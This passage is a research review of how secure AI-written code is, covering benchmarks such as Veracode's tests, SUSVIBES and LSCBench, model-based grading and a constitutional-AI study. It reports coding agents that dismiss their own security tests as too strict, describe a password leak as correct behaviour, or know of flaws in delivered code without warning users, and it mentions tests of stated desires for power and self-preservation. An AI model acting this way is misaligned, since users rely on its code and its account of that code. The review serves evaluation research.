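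| Share of programs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | with PromSec | GPT-4o | with PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CodeQL warning | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| No Bearer warning | 64% | 73% | 64% | 69% |
| No Bandit warning | 75% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| Passes all functional tests | 51% | 32% | 60% | 46% |
| Passes functional tests, no warning at all | 32% | 24% | 38% | 36% |

Judged by Bearer alone, PromSec made both models' code look safer, but it also broke so many programs that the share of working programs without warnings went down. The drop was smaller for GPT-4o and depends on how strictly functionality is scored. When Dai and colleagues gave partial credit to programs that passed some of their functional tests, GPT-4o did about equally well with and without PromSec.

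The fine-tuning methods did no better. On BigCodeBench, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec all lowered the combined score of the models they were meant to improve. CodeGuard+ raised it for two of the five open models, CodeLlama and Mistral, but it had an advantage because it requires the weakness to avoid as an input, and the researchers supplied the ones the analysers had found in the unaided model's code. On a second set of 1,201 tasks, almost nothing helped. That set is weaker evidence because even GPT-4o passed all the functional tests on only 9% of the tasks, which leaves little room to see a difference.

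To find out why programs stopped working, the researchers read examples from one model, DeepSeek-Coder, in which a working but insecure program had become secure but broken. In most cases the method had removed the risky code. With PromSec, this happened in 92% of the 63 examples. One task asked for code to create files in a folder. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote the import statements and the first line of the function and then stopped, which left an empty function with nothing for an analyser to flag. A few of the other outputs were gibberish, such as the word "task" repeated over and over.

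The static analysers also missed most of the flaws. The researchers checked a sample of programs by hand and listed the results for 42 of them, of which they judged 21 to be vulnerable. CodeQL found 2 of the 21, Bandit 3 and Bearer 9. Bearer also raised six false alarms, while CodeQL raised none. (They tried two language models as detectors as well. One of them flagged all 42 programs.)

Even these hand-made labels depend on judgement. Dai and colleagues present one program as containing a vulnerability that CodeQL missed. The program was supposed to run a backup script chosen by the user and record the result, and they call it vulnerable because it doesn't check the script for malicious commands first. But the task requires running the script, and if only the machine's administrator can choose it, there may be no vulnerability.

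*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), a later evaluation, supports the main finding. When programs also had to pass functional tests and several analysers, SafeCoder's score fell from 54.6% under CodeQL alone to 10.2%, SVEN's from 66.3% to 7.0%, and PromSec's from 98.5% to 15.5%. Between 37% and 60% of the outputs didn't work, and analysers were especially likely to classify those as secure.

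### Veracode's 2026 results

The most widely reported figures on the security of AI-written code come from Veracode, a company that sells code-security products. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the test, which has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses. The weaknesses are SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and log injection, in which an attacker sends text containing a line break to add a fake entry to a program's log.

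In each task, the model completes a function from a comment, without any request for secure code. Veracode's own static analyser then looks for known flaws. The company reports that nearly all the programs compile, but this doesn't show that they do what the comments asked.

The average pass rate was 56% in July 2026, up from 55% when the series began a year earlier. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the series had covered more than 100 models by then. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 new models, at 68%, and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts six of the 11 between 50% and 53%.

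In its more encouraging October update, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. The announcement gives the previous high as 68%, but that was only July's best score. A year earlier, Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini on the same kind of test. Each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 percentage points, so the new leaders may be ahead of GPT-5 Mini by a single task. Even a five-point difference could easily be luck on a test this small.

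The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that the October figure covers 18 models and the July figure 11, so part of the increase may come from adding stronger models to the list. He also noticed that the published breakdowns don't match the average:

| Pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
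|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Mean of these four | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Published average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Veracode hasn't explained the difference. Vonk suggests that the weaknesses might have different numbers of tasks, but in the design Veracode described in the spring, each has 20, so the mean of the four should equal the overall average. A more likely explanation is that the breakdowns cover more models than the headline figure. In October, larger models averaged 55% and small ones 51%, so no mixture of the two could average 62%. If the breakdowns include older models, they would hardly change when new models improve, and the table would be little help in judging which weaknesses the newest models have learned to avoid.

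Veracode has a commercial interest in these results. According to Vonk, its October post concludes that a mid-priced model combined with Veracode's scanner is better than a top model without a scanner. That may well be true, but Veracode designs the tasks, makes the analyser that marks them and sells scanning as the remedy, so it would help if outsiders could check how it calculated the average.

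### Why the percentages cannot be compared

A program passes Veracode's test if an analyser finds nothing wrong with it, and passes CWEval if it works and withstands an attack. A program that does nothing, or one that works but has a flaw the analyser misses, passes Veracode's test and fails CWEval. A working, secure program that triggers a false alarm fails Veracode's test and passes CWEval. An analyser's pass rate can therefore be higher or lower than the joint pass rate for the same programs, and neither can be calculated from the other. In the GPT-4o results above, the same programs had a pass rate of 99% with one analyser, 64% with another, and 38% when they also had to work and pass all three analysers.

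Joint pass rates can also differ greatly between sets of tasks. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a July study of four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. (Checkmarx, another security company, paid for the study but said it had no influence on the design or conclusions.) The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the intended flaw. On CWEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro's joint pass rate was about 66%. Since the model and the kind of score are the same, most of the gap probably comes from how hard the tasks and attacks are. Joint pass rates can be safely compared only within a single benchmark, with the same tasks and scoring.

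### What a short task can show

A short task can show whether a model uses a familiar defence without being asked. For example, the whole defence against SQL injection fits in one line. A model that includes that line unprompted in 20 varied tasks very likely does so routinely.

When a model fails, the reason is less clear, because the surrounding code matters so much. One group of CWEval tasks involves checking the signature on a digital token that proves who a user is. Across all 32 models, 73% of the working programs in Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. To read a token with the usual Python library, a programmer must specify which signing method to accept, so nearly every program did. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the models knew more about signatures in Python. Python did much worse on tasks that load YAML, a format for settings files. On those tasks, 80% of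 the working programs were insecure, mostly because they used an unsafe loader that the task had already imported. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, none were. Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models tend to follow the shortest path that the language or the prompt offers.

Of the weaknesses in Veracode's test, models avoid log injection least often, and nearly all working programs on CWEval have it too, so an unreliable analyser is probably not the main cause. Veracode attributes the failures to the difficulty of following data through many functions and files, but this can't be the whole explanation, because CWEval's tasks need only one function. In the programs that Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected, the models wrote the user's message into the log without removing the line breaks, which would have taken one extra step. Perhaps the models lack the habit,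 or perhaps they assume that another part of the program cleans the text first. Programmers also disagree about which part should do the checking, as with the C function whose callers were responsible for checking the length.

A benchmark of single functions can't show which part of a program is responsible, because it leaves out the rest of the program. It also can't test a defence that depends on several parts working together, such as a rule that users may see only their own files, because one function may enforce the rule while another omits it.

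Vonk ran into both limits when he checked his own website, which he builds with an AI model. In one place, the site inserts search results into the page in a way that would normally allow cross-site scripting. This is safe only if the search library removes dangerous text first, and none of Veracode's tests would check an assumption like that. He was more confident that log injection could not happen in his sign-up form, but only because he had traced the email address from the form to the log himself. Testing whether a model can get this right requires a whole program to attack, which benchmarks such as BaxBench and LSCBench provide.

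## Benchmarks that attack programs written by coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and test code. Many people now describe a feature to an agent and accept the result with little review, which is known as vibe coding. To find out how secure the results are, researchers have agents write or extend whole programs, then run and attack them. They must choose the attacks beforehand, so somebody must already know what a secure version would do.

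### Three earlier benchmarks

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) has models write the server side of a web application, the part that stores data and answers visitors' requests. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each in 14 programming frameworks. Experts wrote the attacks. In the 2025 results, the best joint pass rate, for programs that both worked and withstood the attacks, was 35%. The attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. Models start from an empty folder, so they never have to fit their code into an existing project.

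The SUSVIBES benchmark in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 186 tasks from the history of open-source Python projects. For each task, the researchers found a commit that had fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version before it, and had an agent delete the feature that contained the flaw. Another agent described the missing feature without mentioning security. The agent under test then has to write the feature again, in projects that average 236,000 lines. The projects' own programmers wrote most of the tests, but the researchers rewrote security tests that accepted only one solution.

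In one task, the agent had to rewrite the password check in Django, a popular web framework. The secure version takes about the same time whether or not an account exists and has a usable password. The agent's version returned immediately for some accounts, so an outsider could tell from the response times that those usernames exist. The function always gave the right answer, so it passed the functional tests.

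Claude Sonnet 4, running in a tool called SWE-agent, solved the most tasks. Its code worked for 57.0% of tasks and was also secure for 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. Gemini 3 Pro produced code that was both working and secure for slightly more tasks, 12.9%, but had far fewer working solutions overall. Zhao and colleagues also tested Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer versions have since replaced all four models.

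*RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the lowest scores of the three, but it scans the code instead of attacking it. Five models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were asked to rewrite 105 Java functions in which CodeQL and human reviewers had found a weakness. CodeQL scans the new version, and if it raises a warning, a group of language models decides whether the warning is a false alarm. No model reached a joint rate of 6% on its first attempt. Most of the failures were in code that didn't work, and even the best model on the functional tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed them only 16% of the time. More than half of the tasks concern a single weakness, log injection. All five models are very old by now, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

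### How LSCBench constructs and checks its tasks

The most thorough of these benchmarks is LSCBench, introduced in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026). It starts from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Of these, 115 came from public CVEs, and five security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' software.

Each vulnerability becomes three tasks, making 450 in total. In the smallest, the researchers remove only the functions that the security fix changed, usually about 94 lines, and the agent writes replacements. In the next, they remove the whole files containing those functions. In the largest, the agent has to rebuild a good part of the project, a median of 2,480 lines. Wu and colleagues describe this as building the source code from scratch, but the task covered the entire project for only 68 of the 150 vulnerabilities.

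The specifications describe what the code should do but don't mention security. For example, one task is to rebuild a service that attaches storage drives by running a system command. The specification gives the parts of the command, but not how the program should pass them to the operating system. Four of the six agents tested passed them as a list, so text in a drive's address can't turn into a second command. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined them into one string, which is the same mistake as building an SQL query by joining strings. Their versions also passed the functional tests.

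Many of the public vulnerabilities came with tests, but the experts found these unsuitable for grading. Some only searched the source text for a keyword or an error message, so a vulnerable program could pass if somebody added the right words in a comment. Wu and colleagues had new tests written that attack the running program, and checked them by submitting programs whose correct result was known:

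| Program submitted | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| The vulnerable original | must pass | must fail |
| The repaired original | must pass | must pass |
| The vulnerable original, with the repair pasted in as comments | no requirement | must fail |
| The task with nothing filled in | must fail | must fail |

The check in the third row catches tests that read the code but don't measure its behavior. If a task failed any of these checks, the researchers dropped the whole vulnerability.

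They also deleted anything that would give away the answer, including the project's history and leftover compiled files, and cut off internet access. An agent gets one attempt at each task. It can build the program, run it and write its own tests, but it never sees the hidden tests.

### Results for six agents

Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and the other five models in Anthropic's Claude Code, each at its highest reasoning setting. The last column counts a vulnerability only if the agent wrote working, secure code at all three sizes.

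| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working programs | Secure at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

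Fable 5 secured 113 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol secured 111, so their order at the top of the ranking means very little. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's working programs were as secure as GLM-5.3's, and its joint rate is clearly lower only because it wrote fewer programs that worked. Kimi-K3 is the only model that stands out on security itself. It wrote more working programs than any other model and left a flaw in 82% of them.

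Of the 450 tasks, 252 (56%) were not secured by any agent. At least one agent secured each of the other 198, but the best single agent secured only 113. A team of different models might therefore do better than any single agent, but only if the team could identify which answer was secure.

Agents that had to write more of the program didn't consistently produce less secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate was 20% on the smallest tasks and 31% on the largest, while DeepSeek's fell from 23% to 16%. Overall, three models did better on the largest tasks than on the smallest, and three did worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the design that had the flaw, while one writing the whole module can choose a safer design. This is plausible for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the other results are too mixed to establish it.

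The agents' own testing did not help much either. In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a tool that imports settings from uploaded files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, none of which tried a malicious file. It found and fixed a bug that reported a corrupted file as a success, and its program passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But the program read the files with a library's default loader, which lets a file create arbitrary objects inside the program, and it failed all four security tests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader.

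The experts read 20 failed attempts by each model and found that this was typical of Kimi-K3, which treated the specification as a complete list of requirements. When its own tests did reveal a security problem, it sometimes dismissed the test as too strict. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often failed instead by reproducing the project's public code from memory, along with the vulnerability.

### Local checks and unstated policies

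The most useful result for the study of vague standards is the difference between types of weakness. Wu and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities into eight families according to what the defence has to do, and pooled the results of all six models:

| Family | Vulnerabilities | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% |
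| Loading stored objects | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

Programmers can usually see the danger of a memory error in the code they are writing and prevent it there. One task involved the image library libheif, where an image can refer to other images. The vulnerable code took the first item from the list of references without checking whether the list was empty. Five of the six agents included a check, each in its own way. Qwen3.8-Max did not discuss the danger in its transcript, and seems to have included the check because people normally write loops over lists that way. GPT-5.6 Sol left the check out, and its program crashed on every malformed image.

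In server-side request forgery, someone gets a server to fetch something they could not reach themselves, such as a page on the company's internal network or a private file. The server is supposed to fetch things, so the flaw is that it fetches from the wrong place. For a task based on LocalAI, a program for running AI models, the agents had to write a function that retrieves a file from a given address. The real fix added a rule that local files must be inside the models folder. The specification didn't mention this rule, and none of the six agents added it.

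Information exposure means that a program reveals data to people who shouldn't have it. In this example, syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software, prints its own settings in its reports, including a password. The fix was to exclude two fields from the printout. All six agents printed them, because syft printed the neighbouring settings in the same way. Fable 5 ran the program to confirm that the fields appeared and reported this as correct behaviour.

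Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well, and that they don't think through how people will use or attack it later. The defences at the bottom of the table depend on policies that the specifications never stated, such as which files a visitor may read or which settings are private. The hard part is realising that the program needs such a policy, since adding it in the LocalAI and syft cases would take only a line or two of code.

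The two lowest figures come from small samples, though the failures are very consistent. Six agents made 144 attempts across eight information-exposure vulnerabilities at three sizes, and one attempt succeeded. For request forgery, 3 of 126 attempts succeeded.

The middle of the table fits the explanation less well. Access control is also a matter of policy, yet the agents did about as well on it as on loading stored objects, where choosing the safe loader can be enough. Results also vary widely within families. The agents secured 35% of the tasks on operating-system command injection but only 5% of those on code injection, where a visitor's text runs as part of the program. Log injection, from the previous section, is another exception, because its defence is local but models rarely include it. So a local defence is probably only part of the explanation. Familiarity may also matter, since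 models have seen programmers check for an empty list far more often than remove line breaks from a log message.

It is also debatable whether an agent should be expected to follow a policy it was never given. If only a trusted administrator could choose the address, reading any file on the machine might be acceptable. The LSCBench tasks come from flaws that the projects or companies treated as vulnerabilities, so somebody had already decided on a policy, and the agent had to infer it. That seems fair to expect for a field called "password". In other cases, a careful human contractor might have asked, but the agents could not because the researchers had turned off the interactive tools.

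### What happens when the request mentions security

A low score on a task that never asks for security could mean that the agent can't write secure code, or that it can but doesn't unless asked. To tell which, Wu and colleagues reran four of the models with a one-sentence security reminder that didn't name any flaw. The agent was told to make the code secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities, while still meeting the functional requirements.

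| Model | Working | Working, with reminder | Working and secure | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Three of the models improved by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points without breaking more programs, which is a large effect for a one-sentence reminder. Those models could evidently secure many programs that they had left open to attack. However, even GPT-5.6 Sol left more than half of the tasks insecure. With the reminder, the three models secured about half of the tasks on memory safety, file paths and loading stored objects, but failed nearly all of those on information exposure and request forgery. The reminder apparently led them to apply familiar defences more often, but not to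 work out policies that nobody had stated.

The reminder may do less for other models and tasks. Zhao and colleagues already included a light reminder in the SUSVIBES requests, and Claude Sonnet 4's joint rate was still only 11.8%. When they gave it a list of weakness types and had it choose the likely ones before writing any code, the joint rate rose to 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Telling the agent the correct type raised the joint rate to 15.1%. With 186 tasks, these are gains of five and six tasks. When the agent chose the types itself, it picked about seven per task, though usually only one was right, and still missed at least a third of the right ones.

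The Checkmarx-funded study from July 2026, which the previous section mentioned, tried several kinds of instruction. Ilya Kabanov, of a research organisation called The Weather Report, took the tasks from SUSVIBES and CyberSecEval and tested two Google models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. All three companies have released newer models since. With no special instructions, the joint pass rate was between 24% and 36%. (That is how Lagonsin reports it. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* page gives the same range as the share of *working* code that was secure, in which case the joint rates would be a little lower, somewhere between 20% and 34%.)

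A general reminder to follow security best practice raised results on the SUSVIBES tasks by only 1 to 8 points. Asking the models to reason harder halved the number of working solutions without making them more secure. Having the model first write a threat model, a description of who might attack the program and how, helped most. According to Lagonsin, this raised the share of answers that were both working and secure to 43–49%, and a separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. The two steps together used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

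Having the agent write a threat model worked better than giving it a reminder. This is encouraging because a threat model makes the agent write down some of the policies that the request left out. But in several cases that Kabanov examined, the agent named the exact defence its code needed and then wrote the code without it.

### Flaws copied from existing code

One reason a model might leave out a defence it knows about is that the surrounding code lacks it too. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested this by giving agents the same task in two versions of a project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure.

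Their first experiment used 96 tasks adapted from a successor to BaxBench. The agent, running Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GLM-5.3, wrote a new server application in a folder that also held up to five finished ones. It didn't need these for the task, and the request didn't mention them. Compared with having no finished applications in the folder, insecure ones lowered the joint pass rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

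The second experiment used 20 memory errors from five large C and C++ projects. The researchers removed the code that had contained each error, along with any check that belonged there. They edited similar passages elsewhere in the project to be secure in one version and insecure in the other. The average difference between the two versions was 35.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time in the secure version and 42% in the insecure one. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers added for this experiment, also did much worse in the insecure version.

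The design makes it fairly certain that the surrounding code caused the difference. The size of the effect is harder to generalise, because the researchers chose places where the project contained similar code to copy, and a typical task may have none. They also counted a C or C++ program as working if it compiled, which is a much lower standard than passing functional tests.

In the first experiment, neighbours with flaws that could not occur in the new application made little difference. So the agents seem to copy particular patterns rather than just becoming careless around bad code. Asking them to follow the project's style increased the difference in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. A warning about existing bugs, or a general security reminder, reduced it to between 11 and 32 points. But in the first experiment, agents given the warning also benefited less from secure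 neighbours than agents told to follow the project's style. The warning may have made them rely less on all existing code, without helping them tell good examples from bad.

Sun and colleagues also asked agents whether the vulnerable programs they had written in the second experiment contained any bugs. On average, the three models identified the specific vulnerability 69.9% of the time. But when delivering the code, Opus 5.5 had warned the user about the flaw in 12% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 had never done so. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of answers the agent cited another part of the project with a similar flaw.

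This result is encouraging for self-critique, since a plain question led the models to find most of these flaws without any hint about security. But the researchers asked the question only about programs they knew were vulnerable, so the 69.9% measures recall, and there is no matching figure for precision.

### Objections and newer scores

Wu and colleagues chose difficult tasks for LSCBench. They ranked the public vulnerabilities by how many files the fix touched, how many lines it changed, and how large the project was. For each language they took the hardest, while including every type of weakness. The final selection also favoured severe types. So, as with the benchmarks of short tasks, the scores don't measure how often agents write insecure code in general. They also aren't evidence that agents are worse than people, because human programmers wrote the original vulnerable code. But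 the ranking didn't use the tested models' performance, so it shouldn't favour any of them.

The headline figures come from requests that never mention security, so they measure what agents do by default rather than whether they can write secure code. Default behavior is what matters to users who don't know what to ask for. The reminder results are a better guide to what the models are capable of, and they are nearly twice as high for GPT-5.6 Sol.

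A more awkward problem is that Qwen3.8-Max, one of the six tested models, helped to write the tests and drafted the specifications. Several of the researchers also work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen. A model might follow a specification more easily if it is written in the model's own style. Wu and colleagues point out that Qwen finished in the middle of the ranking, but it might have finished lower if it hadn't been involved. The human experts reviewed every test and every clause of the specifications. Qwen's involvement also can't explain why all six models failed on the same types of weakness.

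Anthropic's safety filter also rejected some of Fable 5's attempts, and LSCBench counts these as failures. That is reasonable from the user's point of view, since a rejected request produces no program, but a rejection doesn't show whether the model can write secure code. These rejections probably had little effect on the score. Only 40 of Fable 5's 450 attempts failed the functional tests for any reason. If all 40 had worked, and been secure as often as its other working programs, its joint rate would have been 27.6% instead of 25.1%.

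The scores are also going out of date quickly, as newer versions have already replaced Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi-K3. The best evidence of how much newer versions change the scores comes from Endor Labs, a security company that runs a public leaderboard based on SUSVIBES. Endor Labs reports that in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working code for 78.2% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 10.6%. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, reached 87.2% and 37.4% with the same agent software. The second figure was nearly double Fable 5's and the highest the company had recorded at the time.

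These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues. Endor Labs describes the benchmark as having 200 tasks, the number it had before the researchers reduced it to 186. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent has a joint rate of 7.8% on the leaderboard, compared with 11.8% in the researchers' results. But these differences are far too small to explain the rise within the leaderboard.

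Some of the results might come from memory, because the projects and their security fixes are public. Endor Labs says Fable 5's first results looked strong until it confirmed that the model had recalled a substantial number of solutions from its training data. On LSCBench, the same model often recalled the vulnerable version of the code. So a model's memory of public code can raise or lower its score, depending on which version it learned, and neither effect would carry over to a company's private software.

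## Grading against a loosely worded standard with a language model

Security tests work when somebody knows the flaw and can write an attack for it, which isn't always possible. For example, a program can keep a password in its source code or use an outdated cipher and still behave normally when it runs. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark that attacks the running program for most types of vulnerability, but leaves cases like these to a model grader, a language model that scores another model's output. Researchers also use model graders to decide whether a bug report is right, because tests can't check a written report.

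The grader needs a standard to apply, and the wording of that standard can change the results a great deal.

### Three ways to word the standard

Suppose a model has to use Flask, a Python web framework, to write a page that displays the user's search term. The usual mistake is to insert the term into the page unchanged, which allows cross-site scripting. The defence is to encode the term first, so that the browser displays any code in it instead of running it.

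```
# inserts the text unchanged
return "<p>Results for " + term + "</p>"

# encodes it first
return "<p>Results for " + escape(term) + "</p>"
```

The loosest standard is a single general question, such as "Is this code secure?" Almost any grader would reject the first version, which doesn't encode the text. But suppose a second version encodes the text and leaves on Flask's debugging mode, which programmers should turn off before they put a site on the internet. The grader has to guess whether this is a finished site or a demonstration, because the task doesn't specify which.

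A second option is a scale from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable), where any score of 3 or more counts as vulnerable. This lets the grader separate small problems from serious ones, but it doesn't settle whether debugging mode deserves a 2 or a 3. If many programs have that problem, a slightly stricter grader could turn a low failure rate into a high one.

The third is a yes-or-no criterion written for this task: "Does the page encode the search term before displaying it?" Two graders should nearly always give the same answer, and neither will mention the debugging mode. The wording still needs care. A criterion that required a call to `escape` would fail some secure programs, because Flask's page templates normally encode text automatically.

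A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey the use of rubrics with language models in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. They call a single overall verdict "holistic" and a minimal yes-or-no criterion "atomic". "Analytic" rubrics fall between the two and score several qualities separately.

### A grader that flagged 85% of ordinary code

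*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tested whether the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when the prompt mentions topics politically sensitive in China. A model grader scored the code from 1 to 5. With ordinary prompts, 19% of the answers were vulnerable, compared with 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. To check the grader, one person scored 85 of the answers, and the grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

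In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the forum user gersonkroiz tried to repeat this with 20 tasks and five answers to each. The political phrases made no noticeable difference, but the grader flagged 85% of the answers to ordinary prompts. Another participant suspected that the tasks were too hard for DeepSeek or that the grader was raising false alarms. The original poster, who had no security background and wasn't sure how to define "vulnerable", thought the grading prompt might be at fault.

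The other participant, a web developer, then read the ordinary answers and agreed with the grader's assessment that DeepSeek's code was very insecure. The developer also recommended a separate criterion for each task, such as whether the search page encodes the text. gersonkroiz had already tried such yes-or-no graders, and they hadn't shown any effect of the political phrases either. The developer concluded that the method was fine and the problem was the model.

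That may be right about those answers, but it doesn't explain why CrowdStrike found 19% for the same model with the same kind of scale. The tasks differed, and the developer noticed that the new ones seemed designed to have both a secure and an insecure solution, which would raise the failure rate. The graders probably differed too. The replication counted scores of 3 and above as vulnerable, but CrowdStrike doesn't give its cut-off. Nobody ran both graders on the same answers, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the grading.

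The failure to find a political effect is also only weak evidence that there is none. When 85% of answers already fail, there is little room for an increase, and 100 answers per condition would probably be too few to detect a rise from 19% to 27%, even with a perfect grader.

### How graders compare with experts on code

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison of human and model grading. Two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, each judged the same 50 AI-written Python programs. They were to call a program secure if it had no vulnerability exploitable in the context of the task. GPT-5.1 graded using the same definition.

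The two engineers agreed on only 33 of the 50 programs (66%), a kappa of 0.36. The grader's verdicts matched one engineer's on 74% of the programs and the other's on 72%, so they matched each engineer's more often than the engineers' verdicts matched each other. The grader's verdict matched the engineers' on 28 of the 33 programs where they agreed.

Most of the disagreement was about strictness. One engineer called 30 programs secure and the other called 17 secure, so the same code was rated either 60% or 34% secure. The study compared ways of making a model's code safer, and the best one raised the share of working, secure programs on these tasks by 14 points, less than the 26-point gap between the engineers. Using one grader throughout makes such comparisons fairer, because it should be about equally strict with every method. But the absolute percentages depend heavily on whose strictness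 the grader matches.

Graders agree more when they use the same detailed criteria. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied AI-written repairs at Google for bugs such as memory errors, some of which can lead to security vulnerabilities. Every repair had passed the test that exposed the bug. Three developers each wrote their own rubrics for five bugs and judged 52 repairs, agreeing with a kappa of 0.31. When they judged the same repairs again with a colleague's rubric, they often contradicted their earlier verdicts. Three newcomers who used one polished set of rubrics agreed with a kappa of 0.66.

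Shi and colleagues then had a model draft rubrics for more bugs and had people edit them. The editors changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting requirements. Some drafts included requirements that a correct repair didn't need to meet, and ten would have caused good repairs to be rejected for not resembling the original programmers' fix, which is the same mistake as insisting on a call to `escape`. On 115 repairs, a grader using the edited rubrics agreed with the human consensus with a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.38 using the unedited drafts and 0.39 using only the original fix as a reference. The comparison somewhat favours the edited rubrics, because the people who set the correct answers had used them too.

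A grader can be given an even narrower question, such as whether a reported finding matches a known vulnerability. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security answered this question for 50 findings. They agreed with each other on all 50, and the grader agreed with them on 48.

| What people and the grader had to decide | Items | People agreed with one another | Grader agreed with people |
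|---|---|---|---|
| Is this program secure? | 50 | 66% | 72% and 74% |
| Does this repair meet the criteria for this bug? | 115 | 70% | 78% |
| Does this finding match the known vulnerability? | 50 | 100% | 96% |

The studies used different code and different people, and the middle row counts cases where three people agreed, rather than two. Still, the pattern fits the earlier evidence that experts agree more on narrow questions about documented flaws.

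Graders also do well when they can see the results of running the code. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tests whether models can produce working demonstrations of security flaws. In one set of results with 106 valid demonstrations, a strict automatic rule missed 56, while a model grader missed seven and wrongly accepted three. Over all the runs, the grader had 99% precision and 97% recall. Static analysers are a weaker alternative. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) compared several graders with human experts and found that the analysers generally missed more flaws than its own trained grader.

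### One broad principle instead of a list

A grader's verdicts can also be used to train a model, and a loose standard then affects everything the model learns from them. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this, on chatbots rather than code. It used the second stage of Anthropic's constitutional method, in which a scoring model learns from another model's choices between answers.

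They trained two kinds of scoring model this way. For the first, they wrote principles against five specific traits, including a stated desire for power and a stated desire for self-preservation. For the second, they wrote broad principles that amounted roughly to doing what is best for humanity and didn't mention the traits. In tests, the broad model was slightly worse than the specific one at recognising answers that showed the traits. The broad model was better at recognising ordinary harmful answers than a scoring model trained on human feedback. Only large models could recognise many of the traits.

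Kundu and colleagues then used the broad scoring model to train a chatbot. People who compared its answers found it almost as helpful and harmless as a chatbot trained with principles aimed at specific harms. So a single vague principle can guide training surprisingly well, although specific principles gave finer control over particular harms.

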